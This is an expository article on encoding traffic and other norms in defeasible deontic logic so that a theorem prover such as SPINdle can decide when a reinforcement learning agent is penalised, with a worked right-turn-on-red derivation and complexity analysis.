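# Using deontic logic and theorem provers to decide penalties for norm violations in reinforcement learning

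## Norms, rewards and the problem of deciding what to penalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Researchers have used it to train game players, robots and controllers for self-driving vehicles. Many such tasks are subject to norms, such as traffic law or patient confidentiality, and an obvious way to teach an agent to respect a norm is to subtract reward whenever the agent breaks it. This requires a way to decide which actions count as breaches in which situations. One option is to write the norms in a deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, and to identify breaches with a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of premises.

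### How the agent learns

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings is a Markov decision process. Neufeld (2023), in the TU Wien dissertation *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R⟩. S is a set of states, the situations the agent can be in. A gives the actions open to the agent in each state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and a penalty is a negative reward.

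A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. Its worth in a state s is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the longer the agent must wait for them. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the same kind of total for an agent that first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

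Usually the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate Q from experience. In Q-learning, the standard method in the work on provers and norms, the agent takes an action, observes the reward and the next state s′, and corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The agent sometimes acts at random, so that it also tries actions that look poor. If every action available in s′ brings a penalty, the maximum in the formula passes the penalty back to the actions that lead into s′, and the agent can learn to avoid situations in which it would have to break a norm.

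A labelling function L connects the agent's states to the logic in which norms are written. A state may be only a list of coordinates or sensor readings, whereas norms refer to things like red lights and pedestrians. L assigns to each state the set of basic propositions true in it, such as {red_light, pedestrian_near}. Norms can only take account of what is labelled, so even a well-written rule protecting cyclists has no effect on an agent whose labels do not include cyclists.

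### Where to penalise, and how much

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) splits the design of penalties into deciding when to punish the agent and deciding how large the punishment should be. Both decisions are part of what Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) called reward specification, which means encoding ethical information in a reward function. They distinguished this from building the resulting rewards into the agent's learning environment.

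The size of a penalty is the easier decision to illustrate. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a red light, earns a reward of 10 for crossing, and discounts by γ = 0.9 per step. Crossing at once is worth 10, while waiting one step for green is worth 9, so the penalty for crossing on red must exceed 1 to make the robot wait. If the light stays red for three steps, waiting is worth only 7.29, and the penalty must exceed 2.71. The right size therefore depends on the rest of the environment, which the designer may not know. Neufeld treats the penalty as a separate objective from the task reward, a technique known as multi-objective learning, and reports that the method worked in a simplified Pac-Man game whatever the penalty's magnitude.

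Changing the size of a penalty, however, does not help if the penalty applies to the wrong actions. Neufeld illustrates this with an example from traffic law, in which a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe to do so. To apply these rules, a machine also needs two definitions: turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

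A programmer who writes the penalty by hand might assign −1 for driving straight on at a red light, but this misses a driver who turns right into a cyclist. Assigning −1 for any movement at a red light punishes right turns that the law allows, so the agent learns to wait at the junction unnecessarily. The correct condition is a red light and movement, except for a right turn with nothing within a metre. This is still manageable, but it becomes harder when someone adds a second definition of "unsafe" (there may be many) or a duty that overrides the prohibition in an emergency. Each addition takes one new line in the text of the law, but the programmer has to find and rewrite every condition in the penalty function that involves safety or proceeding, some of which may not use either word.

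How serious this problem is depends on the norms. Neufeld's dissertation concedes that existing methods cope well with small sets of obligations and prohibitions that never contradict one another, and for those a prover would be unnecessary. Earlier work had paid less attention to more complex sets of norms. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) surveys earlier methods and finds several that assign rewards and punishments to whatever their designers deem praiseworthy or transgressive, with no systematic way of choosing. Another stores each norm as a separate record of condition, type of norm, action and penalty. These records cannot interact, so an exception in one cannot switch off a prohibition in another.

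The main alternative is to learn the penalties from human demonstrations or feedback. Neufeld objects that there may be too little data for a given task, that nobody has proposed a way to verify that the recorded behaviour is ethical, and that a learned reward is opaque when something goes wrong. These objections are strongest where the norms already exist in writing. For example, inferring the highway code from drivers' behaviour would introduce errors that reading the code would avoid. The objections are weaker for unwritten norms of tact or courtesy, which someone would have to formulate as rules before a prover could use them. With a prover, people no longer have to write the verdict for each combination of circumstances, but they still write the norms, the definitions and the labelling function, and a mistake in any of these will consistently produce wrong penalties.

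### Kinds of norm

The traffic example contains most of the kinds of norm such a system must represent. Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit something, usually under a condition. O(A | B) means that A is obligatory when B holds. F(A | B) means that A is forbidden when B holds, which is the same as O(¬A | B), where ¬ means "not".

An action is permitted in the weak sense if no norm forbids it. According to *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013), logicians long thought this was the only kind of permission. A strong permission is an exception to a prohibition or an obligation. The right turn on red is permitted in this sense, because a prohibition covers it and an explicit permission lifts that prohibition.

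Constitutive norms, or counts-as norms, make one thing count as another in a given context. One example is "turning right counts as proceeding". Broersen and colleagues give another from traffic regulation, "cars count as vehicles". The philosopher John Searle used the idea to separate brute facts, which do not depend on human institutions, from institutional facts, which make sense only within them. Constitutive norms translate the brute facts that an agent's sensors can supply into the institutional terms in which laws are written.

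A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when another obligation is violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as that you should apologise if you have hurt your friend, and that you must pay a fine if the books are not back by the due date. Neufeld's dissertation distinguishes two attitudes behind such rules. Under the first, meeting the secondary obligation makes up for the breach, so a person may violate the primary obligation as often as they like if they then meet the secondary one. Under the second, the breach remains wrong, and the secondary obligation only keeps a bad situation from getting worse. The two kinds of rule can look logically identical, but a designer of penalties has to tell them apart. An agent that pays its fine should perhaps receive no further penalty, but one that harms someone should still receive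 a large penalty even if it does so gently.

Neufeld assembles these pieces into a normative system, a triple

$$\mathcal{N} = \langle \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{R}, \mu \rangle$$

in which 𝒞 is a set of constitutive norms, ℛ a set of regulative norms, and μ a mechanism for resolving conflicts, such as a ranking of the norms or a numerical weight for each. Conflicts are ordinary. In one of the dissertation's examples a general ban on speeding meets a duty to speed when one's child is dying on the way to hospital. A fixed ranking does not always settle matters either. The dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot has three laws in strict order of priority, but circumstances strengthen one law and weaken another until they balance, and the robot circles endlessly around the mineral it was sent to fetch.

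The triple is useful because a system can be violated even when no single regulative norm is violated on its own. For example, a hospital might have the rule "violating patient privacy is forbidden" and the definition "accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy". The rule does not mention files and the definition forbids nothing, so opening file X is a violation only when the two are combined. A penalty function that checks prohibitions one at a time will therefore miss the violation.

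### Where standard deontic logic fails

Putting the norms together calls for a logic, and the textbook candidate is standard deontic logic. It adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that", to ordinary propositional logic, along with three principles:

- K: if O(p → q), then Op → Oq. Whatever an obligatory thing obligatorily brings with it is itself obligatory.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
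- Necessitation: every logical truth is obligatory.

Principle D alone rules out the speeding case, in which two norms pull in opposite directions. Strong permission fares no better. If permitting p means that ¬p is not obligatory, then permitting what another norm forbids is a plain contradiction. Contrary-to-duty obligations fail in a more instructive way, which Roderick Chisholm brought to light in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his four sentences and their most natural translation, with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

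1. Jones ought to go: Og.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t.
4. Jones does not go: ¬g.

These four sentences are compatible, since people often fail to turn up, and it would be worse to have announced a visit as well. But the logic derives a contradiction from them. By K, sentence 2 yields Og → Ot, which together with sentence 1 gives Ot, meaning that Jones ought to tell them. Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, meaning that Jones ought not to tell them. By D, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts O¬t.

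Rewriting the sentences does not help much. If sentence 3 takes the form of sentence 2, as O(¬g → ¬t), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula already follows from Og. The rule about what Jones should do if he stays at home would then add nothing to the duty to go, although it is clearly a separate rule. If instead sentence 2 takes the form of sentence 3, as g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, since a conditional with a false first half is true in ordinary logic.

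Giving up D and accepting the conflict does not solve the problem either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in any logic of this family, a single pair Ot and O¬t makes everything obligatory. For any r, t → (¬t → r) is a logical truth, so it is obligatory by necessitation, and applying K twice gives Or. Since r can be the negation of any action, every action is also forbidden. A learning agent would then be penalised for every action available in that state, and equal penalties would give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

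James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox, published in 1984, shows how standard deontic logic can produce an unacceptable obligation. Its premises are that Smith ought not to murder Jones, that if Smith does murder Jones he ought to do so gently, and that Smith murders Jones. It follows that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and standard deontic logic makes the consequences of an obligation obligatory, so Smith ought to murder Jones. This contradicts the first premise. The derived obligation would be unacceptable even without the contradiction, because an agent trained on it could lose reward for failing to kill.

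The conflict in Chisholm's case comes from two ways of deriving a plain obligation from a conditional one. Factual detachment starts from what is the case. Jones does not go, so he has a duty to keep silent. Deontic detachment starts from what ought to be the case. Jones ought to go, so he ought to do what going would require. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, accepting both without restriction produces the conflict, and logicians have tended to choose one. If they keep only factual detachment, they must accept that a man who is going to murder, though he could still refrain, thereby acquires a duty to murder gently. Keeping only deontic detachment makes it hard to say what a conditional obligation is for, if its condition can come true without producing a plain obligation.

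Factual detachment is the natural choice for penalties because a penalty depends on what the agent did in a state whose facts are already fixed. Neufeld's dissertation accordingly counts O(A | B) as violated when B is true and A is false. The objection about the murderer who could still refrain is much weaker when the agent is judged after the act. It still applies to any system that advises the agent beforehand, since such a system should not recommend a gentle murder when the agent can avoid murder altogether.

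Philosophers have not settled the puzzle. Attaching times to the obligations is not a general solution, because the same difficulty arises in a variant by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which nobody acts and nothing happens in sequence. The variant describes a residential neighbourhood with these conditions: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be signs; there are dogs. Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, suspects that there is no single solution because the puzzle combines several problems, including how the meaning of an unconditional "ought" shifts with context.

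Broersen and colleagues remark that standard deontic logic is no longer considered a standard, and many of its successors handle contrary-to-duty cases better. According to Neufeld's dissertation, most of these successors require a lot of computation, and few have a usable theorem prover. That practical consideration, as much as any philosophical one, led to defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based system in which exceptions or stronger rules can block a conclusion.

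Its use with learning agents began in 2021, when Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori published *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their supervisor removed non-compliant actions from the choices of an agent that had already been trained, or allowed the least bad ones when none complied. Because the agent had learned nothing about the norms, it could not take them into account when planning. In 2022 Neufeld moved the supervisor into training and used its assessments to determine when the agent received a penalty. That version could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations, and in 2024 Neufeld revised it to count violations and to compute the assessments in advance, so that the prover did not have to run at every step. Between 2024 and 2026 further work used automata, simple machines that keep track of what has happened so far, to penalise violations that cannot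 be detected by looking at a single moment. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) studies norm avoidance and tries to establish when an agent is itself responsible for the defeat of a norm that would otherwise have bound it.

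## Writing norms as defeasible rules and deriving obligations from them

In standard deontic logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so a prohibition that follows from a red light still follows when we add that the driver is turning right. In defeasible logic, someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety has a broken wing. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) treats obligations the same way, so a rule can hold in general but be overridden by an exception.

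### The language

The basic statements of DDL are literals. A literal is a proposition, such as *red* for "the light is red", or the negation of one, ¬*red*. A modal literal puts the operator O in front of a literal, so that O(*stop*) means that stopping is obligatory and O(¬*proceed*) means that proceeding is forbidden. A rule has a label r, a list of antecedents and exactly one consequent:

$$r : a_1, \dots, a_n \hookrightarrow_{*} p$$

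The antecedents can be literals or modal literals, and all of them must hold before the rule applies. The consequent is always a plain literal. The hooked arrow stands for any of three arrows of different strength, which Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates with birds:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Emus are birds.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. Birds typically fly.
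- A defeater (⇝) supports no conclusion and can only block one. A heavy animal might not be able to fly.

An animal's heaviness is enough reason not to conclude that it can fly, but not enough to conclude that it can't.

The subscript on the arrow gives the rule's mode. Constitutive rules have the subscript C and yield facts. Regulative rules have the subscript O and yield obligations, so the rule $\textit{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{proceed}$ leads from a red light to O(¬*proceed*). A derived obligation can be an antecedent of another rule, so one duty can trigger another. The notation cannot express obligations about obligations, because no consequent can contain an O.

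The last component is the superiority relation, written >. If two rules have contradictory consequents and r₁ > r₂, then r₁ prevails when both apply. The relation must not contain cycles, and it affects only pairs of rules whose consequents are a literal and its negation. Ranking a parking rule above a speeding rule, for example, has no effect if neither consequent negates the other.

A defeasible deontic theory collects all of this:

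$$D = \langle F, R^{O}, R^{C}, > \rangle$$

F is the set of facts, R^O is the set of regulative rules, and R^C is the set of constitutive rules. As Neufeld observes, this is a formal representation of a normative system and the facts of one situation, in which the superiority relation resolves conflicts. For a learning agent, the labelling function supplies the facts, which change at every step while the norms stay the same.

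### Translating each kind of norm

Neufeld's translation is nearly mechanical:

| Norm | Rule in DDL |
|---|---|
| p is obligatory when q holds | $q \Rightarrow_O p$ |
| p is forbidden when q holds | $q \Rightarrow_O \neg p$ |
| p is explicitly permitted when q holds | $q \leadsto_O p$ |
| x counts as y in context c | $x, c \rightarrow_C y$ |
| norm r₁ has priority over norm r₂ | $r_1 > r_2$ |

Obligations and prohibitions are written as defeasible rules even when no exceptions are known yet. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues did this in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* for a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts. They had only one regulative norm and no conflicts, but making the ban defeasible allowed conflicting norms to be added later.

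A permission works better as a defeater than as an obligation that opposes the ban. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) shows why with the example of a law that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. Suppose the ban is $\textit{light} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{uturn}$ and the permission is $\textit{light}, \textit{sign} \Rightarrow_O \textit{uturn}$. If the permission is the stronger rule, every driver who sees the sign has a duty to make a U-turn. If neither rule is stronger, the two cancel and the U-turn is merely not forbidden, as if no law covered U-turns. A defeater avoids both results because it can block the ban but can never create a duty.

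Counts-as norms are simple when they describe states but awkward when they describe actions. Suppose breaking traffic law is forbidden and jaywalking counts as breaking it. The natural translation has two rules, $\Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{breaklaw}$ and $\textit{jaywalk} \rightarrow_C \textit{breaklaw}$. A prover can derive from these that someone who jaywalks has broken the law, and that breaking the law is forbidden. It cannot derive O(¬*jaywalk*), because no rule has ¬*jaywalk* as its consequent and a DDL rule works only from antecedents to consequent. DDL does not allow contraposition, the step in classical logic that turns "if jaywalking then lawbreaking" into "if no lawbreaking then no jaywalking".

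This mattered to the first supervisor, which looked for prohibitions on the agent's concrete actions. Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced the counts-as norm with a rule that passes the prohibition down. For the pedestrian, this would be

$$O(\neg\textit{breaklaw}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{jaywalk}$$

In the Pac-Man game, eating a ghost is forbidden, and moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is vulnerable and within range to the north. The corresponding rule has those two conditions and the ban on eating as antecedents, and a ban on moving north as its consequent. The rule expresses a constitutive norm, but it is grouped with the regulative rules because it yields an obligation.

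A prohibition on an action applies to every specific way of doing it, but an obligation does not. If eating ghosts is forbidden, every way of eating them is forbidden. But if a driver must proceed at a green light, and turning right is one way of proceeding, it does not follow that the driver must turn right.

The supervisor also adds rules that a legislator would leave unstated. An agent can take only one action at a time, so if it is obliged to go north, it cannot go east without violating that obligation. The translation therefore includes a non-concurrence rule for each pair of actions, under which an obligation to take one forbids the other.

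### Four tags and the conditions for a proof

A prover for DDL labels literals with one of four tags. The triangle Δ concerns definite conclusions and the curly ∂ concerns defeasible ones:

- $+\Delta\, p$: p follows from facts and strict rules alone.
- $-\Delta\, p$: the prover has established that p does not follow from facts and strict rules alone.
- $+\partial\, p$: p has the support of some rule, and this support survives all opposition.
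- $-\partial\, p$: the prover has established that p is not defeasibly provable.

Each tag takes the subscript C for a fact or O for an obligation. $+\partial_O \neg p$ means that p is forbidden, while $-\partial_O \neg p$ means that the prover cannot derive a prohibition on p. Failing to derive a literal does not establish its negation, so a prover may assign $-\partial$ to both *safe* and ¬*safe* if the evidence does not settle the question.

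Definite proof works as in classical logic, by starting with the facts and applying strict rules until nothing new appears. Defeasible proof has to take opposing rules into account. Write R*[p] for the rules of mode * whose consequent is p, and add the subscript sd to leave out defeaters. A rule is applicable if all its antecedents are defeasibly provable, and discarded if at least one of them carries the tag −∂. Then $D \vdash +\partial_* p$ holds if p is definitely provable in the same mode, or if all three of these conditions hold:

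$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad \exists r \in R^{*}_{sd}[p] \text{ that is applicable} \\
&(2)\quad D \vdash -\Delta_{*} \neg p \\
&(3)\quad \forall s \in R^{*}[\neg p]:\ s \text{ is discarded, or } \exists t \in R^{*}_{sd}[p] \text{ applicable with } t > s
\end{aligned}
$$

(1) Some strict or defeasible rule must support p, (2) the opposite of p must not be beyond dispute, and (3) every applicable rule for the opposite must be overridden by a stronger applicable rule for p. Neufeld and colleagues describe this as an argument in three phases: someone presents an argument, someone else raises every counter-argument, and the first person rebuts each of them. Defeaters can be counter-arguments in condition 3 but cannot provide the initial support in condition 1.

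Different rules supporting p can defeat different objections to it, so no single rule has to defeat them all. In Maher's example, a platypus is a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal) and has fur, which are both reasons to call it a mammal. It also lays eggs and has a bill, which are both reasons not to. The monotreme rule is superior to the egg rule, and the fur rule is superior to the bill rule. Together, the two supporting rules defeat both objections, so we can conclude that a platypus is a mammal.

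All three conditions apply within a single mode. A driver who proceeds does not weaken the obligation not to proceed, because the fact *proceed* and the obligation ¬*proceed* never conflict. Without this separation, breaking a norm would cancel it, and no violation could be detected.

The conditions for −∂ mirror those for +∂. A literal receives −∂ if it is not definitely provable and at least one of three things is true: every rule that could support it is discarded, its opposite is definitely provable, or some applicable rule for the opposite has no stronger applicable rule against it. So if two obligations conflict and neither has priority, both receive −∂, and the prover derives neither.

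That behaviour removes the problem that conflicts caused in standard deontic logic. Governatori and colleagues prove that DDL never makes the same literal both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts do not already contain conflicting obligations or permissions. Principle D therefore holds for what the prover derives, although the norms themselves may still conflict. Conflicts also leave unrelated rules unaffected, such as a rule about parking when two rules about speeding conflict. In standard deontic logic, that conflict would make everything obligatory.

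### A right turn on red, by hand

The red-light example can now become a theory. Its four norms, with one addition, give these rules, in which *near* means that another object is within one metre:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ban}: &\quad \textit{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{proceed} \\
\text{turning}: &\quad \textit{right} \rightarrow_C \textit{proceed} \\
\text{closeness}: &\quad \textit{near} \rightarrow_C \neg\textit{safe} \\
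\text{default}: &\quad \Rightarrow_C \textit{safe} \\
\text{exception}: &\quad \textit{red}, \textit{right}, \textit{safe} \leadsto_O \textit{proceed}
\end{aligned}
$$

The default rule has no antecedents and makes a situation safe unless something shows otherwise. It isn't in the four norms, which define only one way of being unsafe and never define *safe*. Without the default, *safe* would never be provable and every right turn on red would be illegal. A person reading the law makes this assumption without noticing, but someone writing the law for a prover must choose it deliberately.

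Suppose first that the driver turns right at a red light and nothing is within a metre. The facts are *red*, *right* and ¬*near*, because the theory for a state and an action contains the labels true in the state, the negations of the others, and the action taken. The derivation runs as follows:

1. *red* and *right* are facts, so both are definitely provable, and therefore defeasibly provable too.
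2. The turning rule is strict and its antecedent is a fact. This gives $+\Delta_C\, \textit{proceed}$: the driver is proceeding.
3. *near* is not a fact and no rule has it as a consequent, so it receives $-\Delta_C$ and $-\partial_C$. This discards the closeness rule.
4. The default rule supports *safe*. Its only opponent was the closeness rule, and ¬*safe* is not definitely provable. This gives $+\partial_C\, \textit{safe}$.
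5. The ban supports O(¬*proceed*), and nothing makes proceeding definitely obligatory, so conditions 1 and 2 hold. Condition 3 fails, because the exception is applicable and no rule is superior to it. This gives $-\partial_O \neg\textit{proceed}$.
6. The only regulative rule for *proceed* is the exception, which is a defeater and supports nothing. This gives $-\partial_O\, \textit{proceed}$.

Proceeding is therefore neither forbidden nor required, and the driver may turn or wait.

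Now put a cyclist half a metre from the car. The first two steps do not change, and the driver still counts as proceeding. Then:

1. *near* is a fact, so the strict closeness rule gives $+\Delta_C \neg\textit{safe}$.
2. *safe* now fails condition 2, because its opposite is definitely provable. This gives $-\partial_C\, \textit{safe}$.
3. The exception has an antecedent with the tag −∂ and is discarded.
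4. The ban has no remaining opponent. This gives $+\partial_O \neg\textit{proceed}$.

The driver is obliged not to proceed and is proceeding, and that pair of conclusions amounts to a violation.

A driver who goes straight also violates the ban, even on an empty road. Under the definition $\textit{straight} \rightarrow_C \textit{proceed}$, going straight counts as proceeding, but *right* is not provable, so the exception is discarded and the ban applies. If the exception did not require *right*, any driver with a metre of clear space would be allowed to drive straight through the red light.

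Suppose the facts leave *near* open, but a faint sensor echo supports it through the defeasible rule $\textit{echo} \Rightarrow_C \textit{near}$. Maher points out that a strict rule has no special force when its antecedents are only defeasibly provable. The closeness rule and the default rule then conflict with equal force, so neither *safe* nor ¬*safe* is provable. The exception requires a proof of safety, so the ban applies. This cautious outcome comes from making safety a condition of the permission.

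### A permission about the wrong thing

The table of translations suggests a simpler rule for the permission. The law permits *turning right*, so the defeater should apparently have *right* as its consequent:

$$\text{naive}: \quad \textit{red}, \textit{safe} \leadsto_O \textit{right}$$

If the naive rule replaces the exception in the first case, the prover derives O(¬*proceed*), written $+\partial_O \neg\textit{proceed}$. It must first check every regulative rule whose consequent is *proceed*, and there are none. The naive rule's consequent is *right*, so it opposes only prohibitions on *right* and leaves the ban on proceeding unopposed. The turning rule still counts a right turn as proceeding, so a driver who uses the permission violates the ban. A human reader can connect the permission to the prohibition through this counts-as norm, but the prover cannot, because two rules conflict only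 if their consequents are a literal and its exact negation. To oppose the prohibition, a permission must therefore have as its consequent the literal that the prohibition negates.

The naive rule does work in the design of the first supervisor, which replaced counts-as norms on actions with rules that pass prohibitions down. There the theory contains $O(\neg\textit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{right}$ instead of the turning rule. The ban forbids proceeding, and this rule would extend the prohibition to turning right, but the naive defeater blocks it whenever *safe* is provable. If the supervisor checks only whether the concrete action is forbidden, it gets the correct answer with and without the cyclist.

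Anyone who moves norms from one version of the supervisor to the other must also rewrite the permissions. The first supervisor's theory describes the state before the agent has chosen an action, so *right* is not among the facts. An exception with *right* as an antecedent would never apply there, and the agent would learn to wait at every red light.

Even the correct exception has a side effect once the theory grows. Suppose the designer adds the rule that nobody may proceed when a police officer signals them to stop, $\textit{officer} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{proceed}$. The defeater for *proceed* blocks every prohibition on proceeding, so the permission to turn right on red would also let drivers ignore the officer. A lawyer would read that permission as an exception to the red-light rule alone. The designer must declare the officer's rule superior to the exception to get the same reading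 from the prover. Condition 3 then succeeds, and the driver must stop. A new prohibition itself still takes only one line, but the designer has to check it against existing permissions with the opposite consequent.

### Strong permission and the absence of a prohibition

Governatori and colleagues define a literal $l$ as weakly permitted in DDL if the theory yields $-\partial_O {\sim}l$, meaning that it fails to prove the opposite, ${\sim}l$, obligatory. Strong permission requires a norm that expressly permits $l$. For an agent that loses reward only when it breaks a norm, neither brings a penalty, so their immediate effect is the same. The prover may also give them the same tag. For example, it returns $-\partial_O \neg\textit{proceed}$ both for a lawful right turn on red, where an exception blocks the ban, and for a car on an open road with no red light, where the ban never applied.

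A weak permission to proceed ends as soon as a new rule prohibits proceeding, but a permission expressed as a defeater survives later prohibitions unless someone ranks them above it. Governatori and colleagues see this as a reason to write explicit permissions even where no prohibition exists yet, because a permission can block future prohibitions in its context.

An action can also be weakly permitted only because a conflict between norms is unresolved. In one of their examples, vehicles must not enter a park, but in an emergency entering is obligatory. If nobody has specified which rule is stronger, an ambulance driver in an emergency has neither a duty to enter nor a duty to stay out. Both options are then weakly permitted, though a legislator would be unlikely to call this freedom of choice. An agent in training would receive no penalty either way, so it would do whatever earned more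 task reward, and its score would not reveal the gap in the norms.

Some systems need to derive permissions so that other rules can use them. For example, a rule may give one person a duty whenever someone else is permitted to enter. Defeaters in the basic logic yield no conclusions, so Governatori and colleagues add permissive rules, written ⇒_P, from which a prover can derive P(l), "l is explicitly permitted". They apply these to Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence. They write the licence rule as $\textit{licence} \Rightarrow_P \textit{credit}$ and rank it above the ban. An applicable permissive rule blocks an equally strong ban without any ranking, but the prover needs the ranking to derive P(*credit*), because it can do so only if a stronger rule defeats each applicable obligation to the contrary.

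Permissive rules can also list options in order of preference. Governatori and colleagues use such a rule to model a provision of the United States Copyright Act that lets the owner of an infringed work recover actual damages or choose statutory damages instead. The second permission takes effect if an opposing obligation rules out the first. Two permissive rules with opposite consequents never conflict, since a person can be permitted both to do something and not to do it.

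An obligation also implies weak permission but not strong permission. If paying is obligatory, a prover can show that not paying is not obligatory, so paying is weakly permitted. But the obligation does not establish that any norm expressly permits paying, which strong permission requires.

Research on weak permission continues outside reinforcement learning. Governatori (2025) lists it among the challenges of using argumentation to reason about norms. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure*, study trials in which no explicit prohibition covers the act and a judge must determine that it was permitted. They model this as a dialogue in which the parties share some knowledge and keep some private. A prover that checks a fixed and complete list of norms avoids that problem because it can compute whether a prohibition is absent, but the people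 who wrote the list must still determine whether it is complete.

### Why the answer comes in linear time

An agent in training may need a verdict at every step, so the prover has to be fast. Most logics that allow exceptions are slow in the worst case. Maher compares defeasible logic with default logic, another well-known system of this kind. Even for very restricted default theories, deciding what follows under every way of applying the defaults is co-NP-hard, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The conclusions of a defeasible theory can be computed in linear time, O(N), where N is the number of symbols in the theory.

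The algorithm first rewrites the theory without defeaters or a superiority relation, by adding propositions that record whether another rule has overridden a given one. Each rewriting needs a single pass and makes the theory larger by at most a constant factor.

The algorithm then simplifies the remaining rules by deletion, taking one conclusion at a time from a list of those it has established but not yet used. If a literal p is defeasibly provable, the algorithm deletes p from the antecedents of every defeasible rule, since that condition is met. If p is refuted, it deletes every defeasible rule that has p as an antecedent, since those rules can never apply. A rule with no antecedents left is an argument for its consequent. A literal becomes defeasibly provable once it has such an argument, no rules for its opposite remain, and its opposite is not definitely provable. The algorithm adds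 each new conclusion to the list and stops when the list is empty.

In the right-turn theory, for instance, no rule concludes *near*, so the prover refutes it at the start and deletes the closeness rule. No remaining rule supports ¬*safe*, so the prover proves *safe* and removes it from the antecedents of the exception.

The linear bound follows from counting deletions. Linked lists take the program straight from a literal to all its occurrences, so each deletion takes a fixed amount of time. Each occurrence can be deleted only once, so the total work is proportional to the number of occurrences. Contests between teams of rules, as with the platypus, don't require a search through combinations, because each rule contributes separately to the case for or against one literal.

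Maher attributes the speed to two further features of the logic. First, only ¬p can conflict with the literal p, so the set of possible conflicts is fixed from the start. The naive permission failed because of this same strict matching. Second, the logic does not detect circular reasoning. If the only rule for p has p as its antecedent, p is unprovable, but the logic cannot establish this and gives p no tag.

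Governatori and colleagues adapt Maher's algorithm to obligations and permissions and prove that it still runs in time linear in the size of the theory, measured as the number of literal occurrences plus the number of rules. They left out strict rules for simplicity and to concentrate on conclusions that new information can overturn. Their version also has no counts-as norms, so their theorem does not directly cover the right-turn theory. Maher's original theorem does cover it if every obligation is rewritten as an ordinary literal. For example, O(*proceed*) becomes a new proposition *due* throughout the theory, and O(¬*proceed*) becomes ¬*due*. Regulative rules then become ordinary rules about these new propositions, and the three conditions for an obligation become Maher's conditions for an ordinary literal. Maher's theorem therefore applies to the whole theory, and the renaming takes only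 one pass.

A linear bound does not specify how much computation each symbol requires. Maher reports that an implementation named Delores handled large, simple theories very quickly, but that the preliminary rewriting had a large constant factor, apparently because it multiplies the number of rules and propositions.

### SPINdle

The supervisor uses SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover for defeasible logic that also accepts modal versions such as DDL. SPINdle takes a theory and returns a list of its literals, each marked as definitely or defeasibly provable or refutable. A single run thus covers every action and abstract concept that the norms mention, and the supervisor picks out the conclusions it needs.

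SPINdle also logs whether each rule is applicable, discarded or defeated. The ban would be logged as defeated for the right turn on an empty road and as discarded for a car with no red light in front of it. An auditor can therefore use the log, but not the tags, to tell an exception from the absence of a prohibition, and can trace an unexpected penalty to the rule behind it. A learned policy alone cannot explain why an action is compliant, and Neufeld and colleagues give this auditability as a reason for choosing DDL.

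### What the speed costs

DDL is propositional and has no quantifiers, so it cannot state "for every cyclist within a metre" as one formula. A designer can write such a rule as a template, but the prover works on its instances, one for each way of filling in the names. A rule about three objects in a scene of ten has 10³ = 1,000 instances, and the prover's time grows linearly with the number of instances. Maher notes that with quantifiers and an unlimited supply of objects, the problem becomes only recursively enumerable, so a systematic search will find any proof that exists but may run forever if there is none.

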